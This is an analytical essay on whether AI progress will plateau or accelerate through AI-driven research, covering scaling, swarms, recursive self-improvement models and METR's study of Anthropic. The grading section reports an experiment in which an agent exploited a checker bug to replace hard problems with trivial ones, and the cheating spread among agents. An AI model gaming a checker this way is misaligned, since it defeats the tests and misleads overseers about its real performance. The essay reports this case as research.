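The philosopher Toby Ord is one of the main proponents of this argument. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he adds that reinforcement learning improves only those abilities for which a reward is easy to verify.

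The gains so far have nevertheless been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and it attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The gains haven't faded quickly either. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous researcher found that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and then continued at roughly that rate.

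The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also increased by a factor of about two, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times. If so, both have already had that boost, and a further acceleration would need another cause.

### Grading superhuman work

Telling good work from bad gets harder as the work surpasses what people can do. Even a very accurate checking program can fail on very hard problems. If the checker wrongly passes one bad solution in 1,000 and a model solves one problem in ten, fewer than 1% of the solutions that pass are bad. But if the model solves only one in 10,000, about ten bad solutions pass for every good one, and training on the solutions that pass mainly teaches the model to exploit the checker.

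Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

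No one has a good estimate of when this problem might halt progress. Kinniment and colleagues already find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. One remedy is to automate the tests, for example by having one model set problems for another or by making models compete. Competition can still work as models improve, because one side can win a game of Go however strong both players are. Another remedy is to judge AI by open-ended results such as scientific progress, but these come slowly and depend partly on luck.

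Mathematics is the most favourable case, because a sound proof checker can verify a proof that no person could have found or would have the patience to read. This limit is therefore more likely to stop progress in some fields than in all of them.

### Deliberate slowdown

Governments or companies could also decide to slow AI down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better basis than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently.

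Kaplan welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so companies could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have permitted o3, even though o3 had a much higher capability score. Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Laws could go further. The bill from Sanders and Casar, for example, would ban superintelligence. Rules have some public support. In a poll of 2,498 Americans reported in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), 61% said AI companies' recent voluntary commitments were "not enough", and 54% of voters wanted the government to set and enforce rules. Genewein and colleagues think a serious accident could increase the pressure, but military and economic rivalry could override it. They give no probability, and it's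 hard to see how anyone could calculate one.

A plateau caused by a rule might also end abruptly. If companies stopped large training runs for two years while chips and algorithms kept improving at the present combined rate of 4.5 times a year, the first run afterwards could use about 20 times as much effective compute for the same money. Better chips alone would allow a little over twice as much.

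### Can the present method reach general intelligence?

Some critics expect a plateau because they think large neural networks trained mainly to predict text lack something that general intelligence needs, and that no realistic amount of data or money will supply it.

Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that scaling up language models would not by itself produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He argues that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. He wants systems that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video and other sensory data, and use it to predict the results of their actions before they act.

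Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. The model has no goal in the world by which to judge its actions, he said, and it stops learning once its developers release it, while an animal learns throughout its life.

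Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel two months later that models generalise far worse than people. The models do very well on difficult tests but make elementary mistakes in ordinary use, and he thought fixing this would take new research ideas, not just more scale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data. He would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, as in older kinds of AI.

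Many academics share some of these doubts. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, over three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that researchers who are optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join AI companies. That could make academics look more sceptical than the field as a whole, and company staff more optimistic.

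The survey's wording also leaves open what counts as a current approach. Genewein and colleagues agree that today's methods are probably insufficient even for AGI, but they distinguish replacing neural networks from adding to them, for example with a longer memory or the ability to keep learning after release. Large teams are already working on such additions. If the additions succeed, the critics may have been wrong to expect a plateau, even if they were right about the models of 2025.

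Later results have weakened some of the criticisms more than others. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is hard to reconcile with the claim that models succeed only on problems close to their training data. Sutton's point about feedback applies less to reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, where a model does get feedback on whether its attempt worked. The point about learning after release still holds, and a mathematical proof doesn't address it. LeCun's argument is mostly about the physical world, so proofs are also poor evidence against it. His argument overlaps with Lerchner's idea of an abstraction barrier.

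The uneven results on open-ended work fit Sutskever's complaint about generalisation, and so do low scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires agents to solve unfamiliar problems. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) reports a best result of about 8% on the benchmark's public tasks, from a team of agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models exist, so this result doesn't show the best that AI can do.

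### Can many agents replace better agents?

If individual agents stopped improving, developers could still run more of them together. People call a large group of agents working on one problem a swarm. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a swarm of 1,000 agents that coordinated through a shared database and reproduced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

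In the simplest swarm, copies of a model work independently and someone keeps the best answer. This makes rare successes common but doesn't extend what the model can do.

Agents that share their findings can do better than agents working independently, because one agent can start from another's partial result. Park and colleagues let agents with no assigned roles communicate through a shared folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a team matched the success rate of about four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

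They found similar gains on two research-like problems. In the first, which was to fit irregular tiles into a space as tightly as possible, four communicating agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and 0.894 for the previous record. The second was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for independent agents and 2,461 for the best human solution. Both problems give a clear score after every attempt. Without such a score, or with too little computing power, independent agents sometimes did better.

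In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that such gains go very far. He argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He also notes that OpenAI's researchers each used 124 times as many tokens, the word fragments models process, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That comparison is suggestive at best, because agents also write code and analyse results, and the number of experiments depends on how many chips are free to run them. His charts extend the results of small experiments to a billion agents, far more than researchers have tested, and he says the data are thinner than he would like.

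Ord's analysis, which Clark summarises, quantifies the diminishing returns from adding agents. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent in the swarm used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could finish in half the time. In general, using ten times as many agents improved performance about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held through six tenfold increases, a million agents would match one agent with between 3⁶ = 729 and 5⁶ = 15,625 times as many tokens. But if a single agent's performance levels off well before it uses that many tokens, the swarm's may level off too.

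Park and colleagues compare a team with the same number of agents working separately, while Ord compares it with one agent working for longer. Their conclusions are compatible because a team that communicates can do much better than agents working separately and still fall short of what one agent could do with the same number of tokens and more time.

The structure of a problem also limits how much adding agents can speed up the work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks as networks of steps, in which an agent can start a step only after other agents have finished the ones it depends on. If 30 of 100 equally long steps have to follow one another, a swarm of any size can finish at most about 3.3 times as fast as one agent. Agents can divide a proof that people already understand into many parts and check them separately, but they may not be able to divide the search for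 a new idea this way, because nobody knows in advance what the parts are.

Poor coordination between agents also wastes some of their potential. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents work well when they use each other as tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they have to cooperate as equals. In one of its tests, four agents had to reach a joint decision. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only some of them, or just one, knew the facts that pointed to the right option. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) reports that most model families chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time.

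One model, Mythos 5, got the group decision right about 85% of the time, so bad coordination may be a temporary weakness. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to design organisations for agents much as they design companies, but now thinks agents have learned to organise the work themselves. But this improvement came from better models, which suggests that swarms add most while individual agents are still improving, and would do less to offset a plateau in the agents themselves.

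Swarms of agents could keep overall progress going for some time in mathematics, software and other work with clear feedback. The Navier–Stokes result, widely attributed to a large swarm, suggests that this progress can include new discoveries. Nobody has published a comparison with a single agent given the same computing power, so it isn't clear how much using many agents contributed.

### Earlier predictions of a plateau

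Critics and journalists have announced a plateau before. In November 2024, the press reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than their developers had hoped. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* described traditional pre-training as saturating. It suggested that research might be slowing down after the first gains from reasoning models, though it would take years to know.

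They were largely right about pre-training at OpenAI. In the figures Cotra and Denain analysed, the loss fell only slowly until early 2026. But overall progress sped up, because reasoning models arrived at about the time pre-training seemed to stall. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising twice as fast as before, even while the loss was close to a plateau.

Claims of a plateau returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Marcus and others took their disappointment as evidence that the method was reaching its limits. Users were disappointed partly because they were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. GPT-5 looked like a modest improvement over o3, though it was a large one over GPT-4. Its time horizon of about three and a half hours on METR's revised tasks was in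 line with rapid growth, and by November 2026 the best models had reached about 40 hours.

These mistakes are weak evidence that the next such prediction will be wrong. Progress continued after 2024 because developers had barely begun to scale reinforcement learning, which is no longer the case. In February 2026, Ord expected some further gains that year from larger models and from more spending on computation when models are used, followed by appreciable slowing in 2027 or later.

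## Can AI that improves AI overcome diminishing returns?

Ord expected progress to slow because each further gain takes more resources than the last. AI could offset these diminishing returns by doing more of the research. If better AI does better research and so produces still better AI, progress might keep its pace or even accelerate as ideas get harder to find. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

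People use the term for feedback loops of very different strength. According to a note by two researchers at METR (July 2026), some apply it whenever AI's abilities help improve AI. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others reserve it for improvement that needs no people at all. By the loosest definition it has already begun, since AI writes much of the leading companies' code. In an economics paper with other colleagues, the two METR researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

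### Good's argument, premise by premise

I. J. Good's premises were that an ultraintelligent machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity and that designing machines is one of these activities. It follows that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but not that it could design a machine better than itself, or that the next machine would be much better.

An explosion therefore needs further premises, which Good left unstated. Each machine must be able to design a better successor, and this must continue for many generations. The improvements must not shrink too quickly, because gains that keep halving, such as 10, 5 and 2.5, never add up to more than 20. And each round must be short enough that the whole process is faster than ordinary progress.

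The philosopher David Thorstad attacks these unstated premises in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't supplied. He adds that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that one slow but essential step can hold back a whole process, and that physics limits how far chips can improve. Finally, he objects that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in ability, as with the ratings of chess programs.

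That last point depends on the scale used to measure progress. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither description is more correct.

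The physical limits seem to be far above the human level, so an intelligence explosion could continue well past that level before reaching them. Thorstad's points about ideas and slow steps are more serious because they could stop an explosion at the start.

The machine in Good's definition is better than any human at everything, so its successors presumably are too. Today's AI companies, however, are concentrating on programming and AI research. Reed (2026) questions in *The Goodhart Singularity* whether general superintelligence would arrive soon after they had automated that research.

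### The simplest model of the loop

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI does all its research. Let *S* be the quality of its software, measured by how many AI researchers the chips can run at once, and let *I* be all the research done so far. The simplest model has two rules:

*S* = *I*^*r*

growth of *I* per month = *k* × *S*

The first rule describes how research improves software. Under the second, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research, and the constant *k* sets the overall speed. The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. Doubling the total research multiplies *S* by 2^*r*, which is 2 if *r* is 1, about 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, and about 1.6 if *r* is 0.7.

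To double *S*, the company has to multiply its total research by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before, but the company now has twice as many AI researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the one before.

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. At the threshold, *r* = 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty. The percentage growth rate of *S* is *k* × *r* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*), which rises as *S* grows if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

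The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 5th | 19.7 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 10th | 87 | 6 | 2.1 |
| All ten together | 321 | 60 | 38 |

With *r* at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and in reality some limit would end it earlier. With *r* at 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes almost 27 years, but AI never stops improving. In the long run, *S* grows roughly as time to the power 2.3, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

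### How large is *r*?

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) tries to answer this question by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, using the number of human researchers to measure effort. The ratio of the two rates, *r*, is 2 if software doubles in quality every six months while total research doubles every twelve, and 1 if both double every six months.

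For language models, they estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between estimates of about eight months for training and about four months for running a model, the second of which includes falling prices. They concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden used values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and 0.6 times as long at the top.

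The range is so wide partly because software progress is hard to measure. The eight-month estimate for training has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If total research doubled every eight months, *r* could be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.6 based on that interval alone. Progress also differs between kinds of software. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms in general, in which close to half of the families had barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year.

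Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the model, however, that rise is too slow to support Thorstad's argument. An 18-fold rise over some four decades is one doubling about every ten years, while chip density doubled about every two, so *r* is about 5, far above the threshold. Their figures for the American economy as a whole give an *r* of only about 0.3.

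So ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an explosion, as long as each improvement adds enough research capacity to compensate. The chip figure is probably too generous, though, because it attributes all the progress to researchers. Chipmakers also spent far more on factories and equipment, and AI companies have similarly bought far more computing power for their experiments.

### Computing for experiments

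Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the "elasticity of substitution", which is high if more of one can largely make up for a lack of the other.

The table shows how much faster research would go if AI multiplied the labour while computing stayed the same, assuming the two are equally important at the start.

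| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, poor substitutes | 1.8 times faster | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1, in between | 3.2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2, good substitutes | 4.3 times | 30 times | 250,000 times |

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from about a decade of data on staffing and computing at four AI companies. Their first model gave about 2.6, which would easily allow an explosion. Their second model used the same data but assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. It gave roughly zero, which would rule out an explosion.

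Even in the middle row, where the elasticity is 1 and the two inputs are equally important, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.41 times as fast. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of software quality then takes 1.78 / 1.41 = 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. Progress would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing an experiment needs. If each doubling of software quality halves that amount, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. This works if small experiments are informative. If an idea has to be tested on a model close in size to the newest one, companies would have to use the saved computing to run bigger experiments.

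### How long each round takes

Software improves in rounds, not continuously as in the model above. A company trains a new AI over weeks or months, and only the finished AI can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite at a definite date.

Suppose each round adds the square of the current level, starting from 1. The level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five rounds. If it grew continuously under the same rule, it would become infinite by the time the first round would have ended. With separate rounds, the level always stays finite, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds and each adds a finite amount.

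Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the rounds get shorter fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on would all be over within 4 years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they would not be enough because their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that the only other requirement is that the gains add up without limit, so adding the same small amount each round would be enough.

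Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could shorten its own training, but they don't claim it could do so forever, and Ord expects the generation time to reach some minimum. That makes infinite growth unlikely even in theory. Growth could still be fast, since five six-month rounds would bring the level to three million in two and a half years.

Ord also points out that models of this kind measure efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour but leave out gains in how intelligent each AI researcher is. He therefore considers them something of a lower bound.

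### A large speed-up with *r* below 1

The value of *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but not how fast it is at first. Eth and Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all the research, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. That would speed up progress immediately, even if the acceleration didn't last.

Suppose software has been doubling in quality every six months, and full automation cuts the first doubling to 0.6 months. If *r* is 0.7, the next six doublings take 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0, 2.6 and 3.6 months. The first seven doublings therefore take about one year in total, instead of three and a half years at the old pace. The eighth takes almost five months, and from the ninth onward each doubling takes longer than the original six months.

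In this example, diminishing returns eventually prevail, but only after software has become more than a hundred times better. Conversely, if *r* were 1.05 and the first doubling took five years, the tenth would still take nearly four. A short, dramatic acceleration is therefore possible even if *r* is below 1, and isn't necessarily near if *r* is above 1.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR. METR accepts no payment for such work, though it uses the companies' models for free. It released the results on 5 November.

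METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
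| The same scores analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

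METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

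Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including measurements of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers. According to the investigators, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together.

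Anthropic's estimates were similar. A document it published in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

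The result surprised some well-informed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The study is good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since the 80% figure is a guess based largely on hidden data. The study also covers the kind of work AI was already best at, so it doesn't show that the models' judgement is also improving twice as fast.

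### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Cotra had no part in METR's study and saw only the public version. Her estimate has three steps, each with its own assumption.

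Cotra first assumes that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, and that only the algorithmic part sped up. For the overall pace to double, the pace of algorithmic progress then has to more than double. In figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute has been growing 11.25-fold a year, the product of a factor of 3.75 from hardware and spending and a factor of 3 from algorithms. If multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same amount to AI's score, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly growth factor, to about 127. Hardware and spending still contribute a factor of 3.75, so algorithms have to contribute about 34, which is 3.2 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. With the higher estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, algorithms need 2.7 times their old pace. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens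 to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Her second assumption is that labour and computing for experiments are about equally important in finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research speed then rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. The increase needed depends heavily on the weight given to labour. A 2.5-fold speed-up needs 6.25 times the labour if that weight is 50%, 3.7 times if it is 70%, and 21 times if it is 30%.

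In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace of progress. She estimates that after several months, labour would need to increase perhaps tenfold, but calls the figure very uncertain. She compares this increase to a researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which is worth more than having ten times as many colleagues.

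As a check, Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12 times. METR (2026) warned in May that people have trouble answering such complicated quantitative questions accurately, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Redwood Research raised similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what the survey question was and how long people had spent on it.

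Thomas Kwa of METR guessed in a July note that Anthropic's overall research would go twice as fast once its researchers were sped up about 3.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree. Most of the gap between his 3.5 and Cotra's 10 may come from what is being doubled. Kwa seems to mean research alone, for which Cotra's second step would give 4. Her final number is larger because she is doubling all progress, including the part that comes from computing power, and then allows for ideas getting harder to find.

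METR's figures also bear on the dispute over experiments. If labour and computing were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, adding AI labour alone could at most double the speed of research. Cotra's first step requires research to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Either labour and computing are better substitutes than that, or Anthropic also got far more out of its experiments, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

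Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound. As AI improves, it would speed up researchers further, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This claim is much stronger than the first, and her own assumptions make it harder to support. If computing for experiments is as important as labour, a loop that runs on software alone accelerates only when *r* is above 2, unless better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. A company whose supply of chips is growing quickly could accelerate more easily, but AI would be only part of the reason for its progress.

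### One jump or a steeper slope?

METR fitted a steeper straight line to AECI scores since October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter dprkay (2026) found that another pattern fits about as well. The scores could have jumped once when Anthropic built Mythos, a larger kind of model than its earlier ones, and then risen about 1.6 times as fast as before.

The two readings lead to different forecasts. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 a year before October 2025. If the trend continues, the line will rise another 29 points over the next year. If there was a single jump and a milder acceleration, it will rise about 25, and if there was a jump but no acceleration, only 15.

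The last possibility is the least likely. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue for a single jump with no other change in pace, but that the internal models in METR's study don't fit this. Choosing between 25 and 29 is much harder with so few models and such large errors. dprkay takes a middle view, that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old pace.

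People, rather than AI, may have caused some of the acceleration. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores and a trend two to three times as steep. If Anthropic got that boost later than OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suspects, a training method that people developed could explain much of what METR measured. METR's investigators favour AI as the main cause, based on evidence they can't publish.

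### Google DeepMind's evidence

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress despite its heavy use of AI for coding, according to Decrypt's summary of the Gemini 4 Argon model card. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

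By contrast, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process runs on its own.

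The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu used the term for AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, which is close to the loosest definition. AI can do a lot of that work while overall progress stays on trend, because the help may only make up for ideas getting harder to find. His comments also cover later models than the October report. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of acceleration by themselves, since the models differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth.

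The October report is more informative because it describes a measured trend. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or the two companies' indexes may measure different things. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined is consistent with progress having accelerated more at some companies than at others.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September, six weeks before METR published its study, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He accepted that AI already helps to improve AI, and expected progress to remain extremely fast compared with almost any other technology. But he saw no sign of a runaway acceleration, and argued that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the present pace. He also warned that he might be wrong,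 since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

To see roughly what his estimate implies, suppose that every gain in AI's ability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain *f* times as large, which produces another in turn, and so on. An initial gain of 1 then leads to a total gain of 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which equals 1 / (1 − *f*) as long as *f* is below 1. At 1, the loop sustains itself. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an *f* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it makes progress 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Greenblatt expected a similar speedup, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

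METR's results imply a stronger loop. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to an *f* of 0.44. If METR is right, Naam's estimate was too low for Anthropic in late 2026, but doubled progress is still well short of an explosion, because the loop would have to be about 2.3 times stronger to sustain itself.

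This comparison is rough because Naam used a more detailed economic model, and because the formula assumes that each gain has had its full effect, which may take more than a year. The loop would also get stronger if AI took over the parts of research that people still do, and weaker if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose faster. A loop that is 2.3 times too weak today could therefore cross the threshold within a few years, or it could stay below it permanently.

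### Disagreements about data and about models

Some of these disputes would end if everyone could see the same measurements, but others would continue because people could still make different assumptions about how research works.

| Disagreement | Mainly about | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress accelerated at all leading companies, or mostly at Anthropic? | Data | Each company keeps its own index and publishes little of it |
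| Did Anthropic's scores jump once or start rising faster? | Data | The two patterns separate as more models appear |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Data, then models | Anthropic redacted the key evidence, and those who saw it interpret it in several ways |
| Do researchers now work ten times as fast? | Models | Cotra's figure depends on the weight she gives to labour |
| Can AI labour make up for a lack of computing power? | Both | Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from one set of data |
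| Is *r* above 1? | Both | Estimates depend on how researchers measure software quality and research effort |
| Could growth become infinite by a definite date? | Models | Ord's proof depends on how short a round can get |

Naam's dispute with Cotra is of both kinds. He wrote before METR's figures were available, and they might have led him to a higher estimate. But he could accept all of them and still reject her extrapolation, because a measured doubling doesn't show how much the next improvement in AI would speed up research. METR's July note, written by economists, describes the link between more capable AI and faster algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of its model. The note lists several ways an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data or computing power and gains that apply only to some kinds of work. It finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming, and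 says a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

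## How can forecasts be tested without an agreed definition?

Better data would settle some disputes about the pace of AI research, but a forecast of superintelligence can stay unresolved even with perfect data, because people can agree on everything an AI does and still disagree about whether it qualifies as superintelligent. Some forecasters deal with this by writing detailed criteria or holding a vote. Others drop the word and forecast a milestone that is easier to check.

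### One question, two answers

In spring 2026, researchers who run a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives criteria for the AI being forecast. The AI must outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, measured against people's performance in 2025. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times the human labour. The median expert put the chance of such an AI at 80% and, if it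 happens, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

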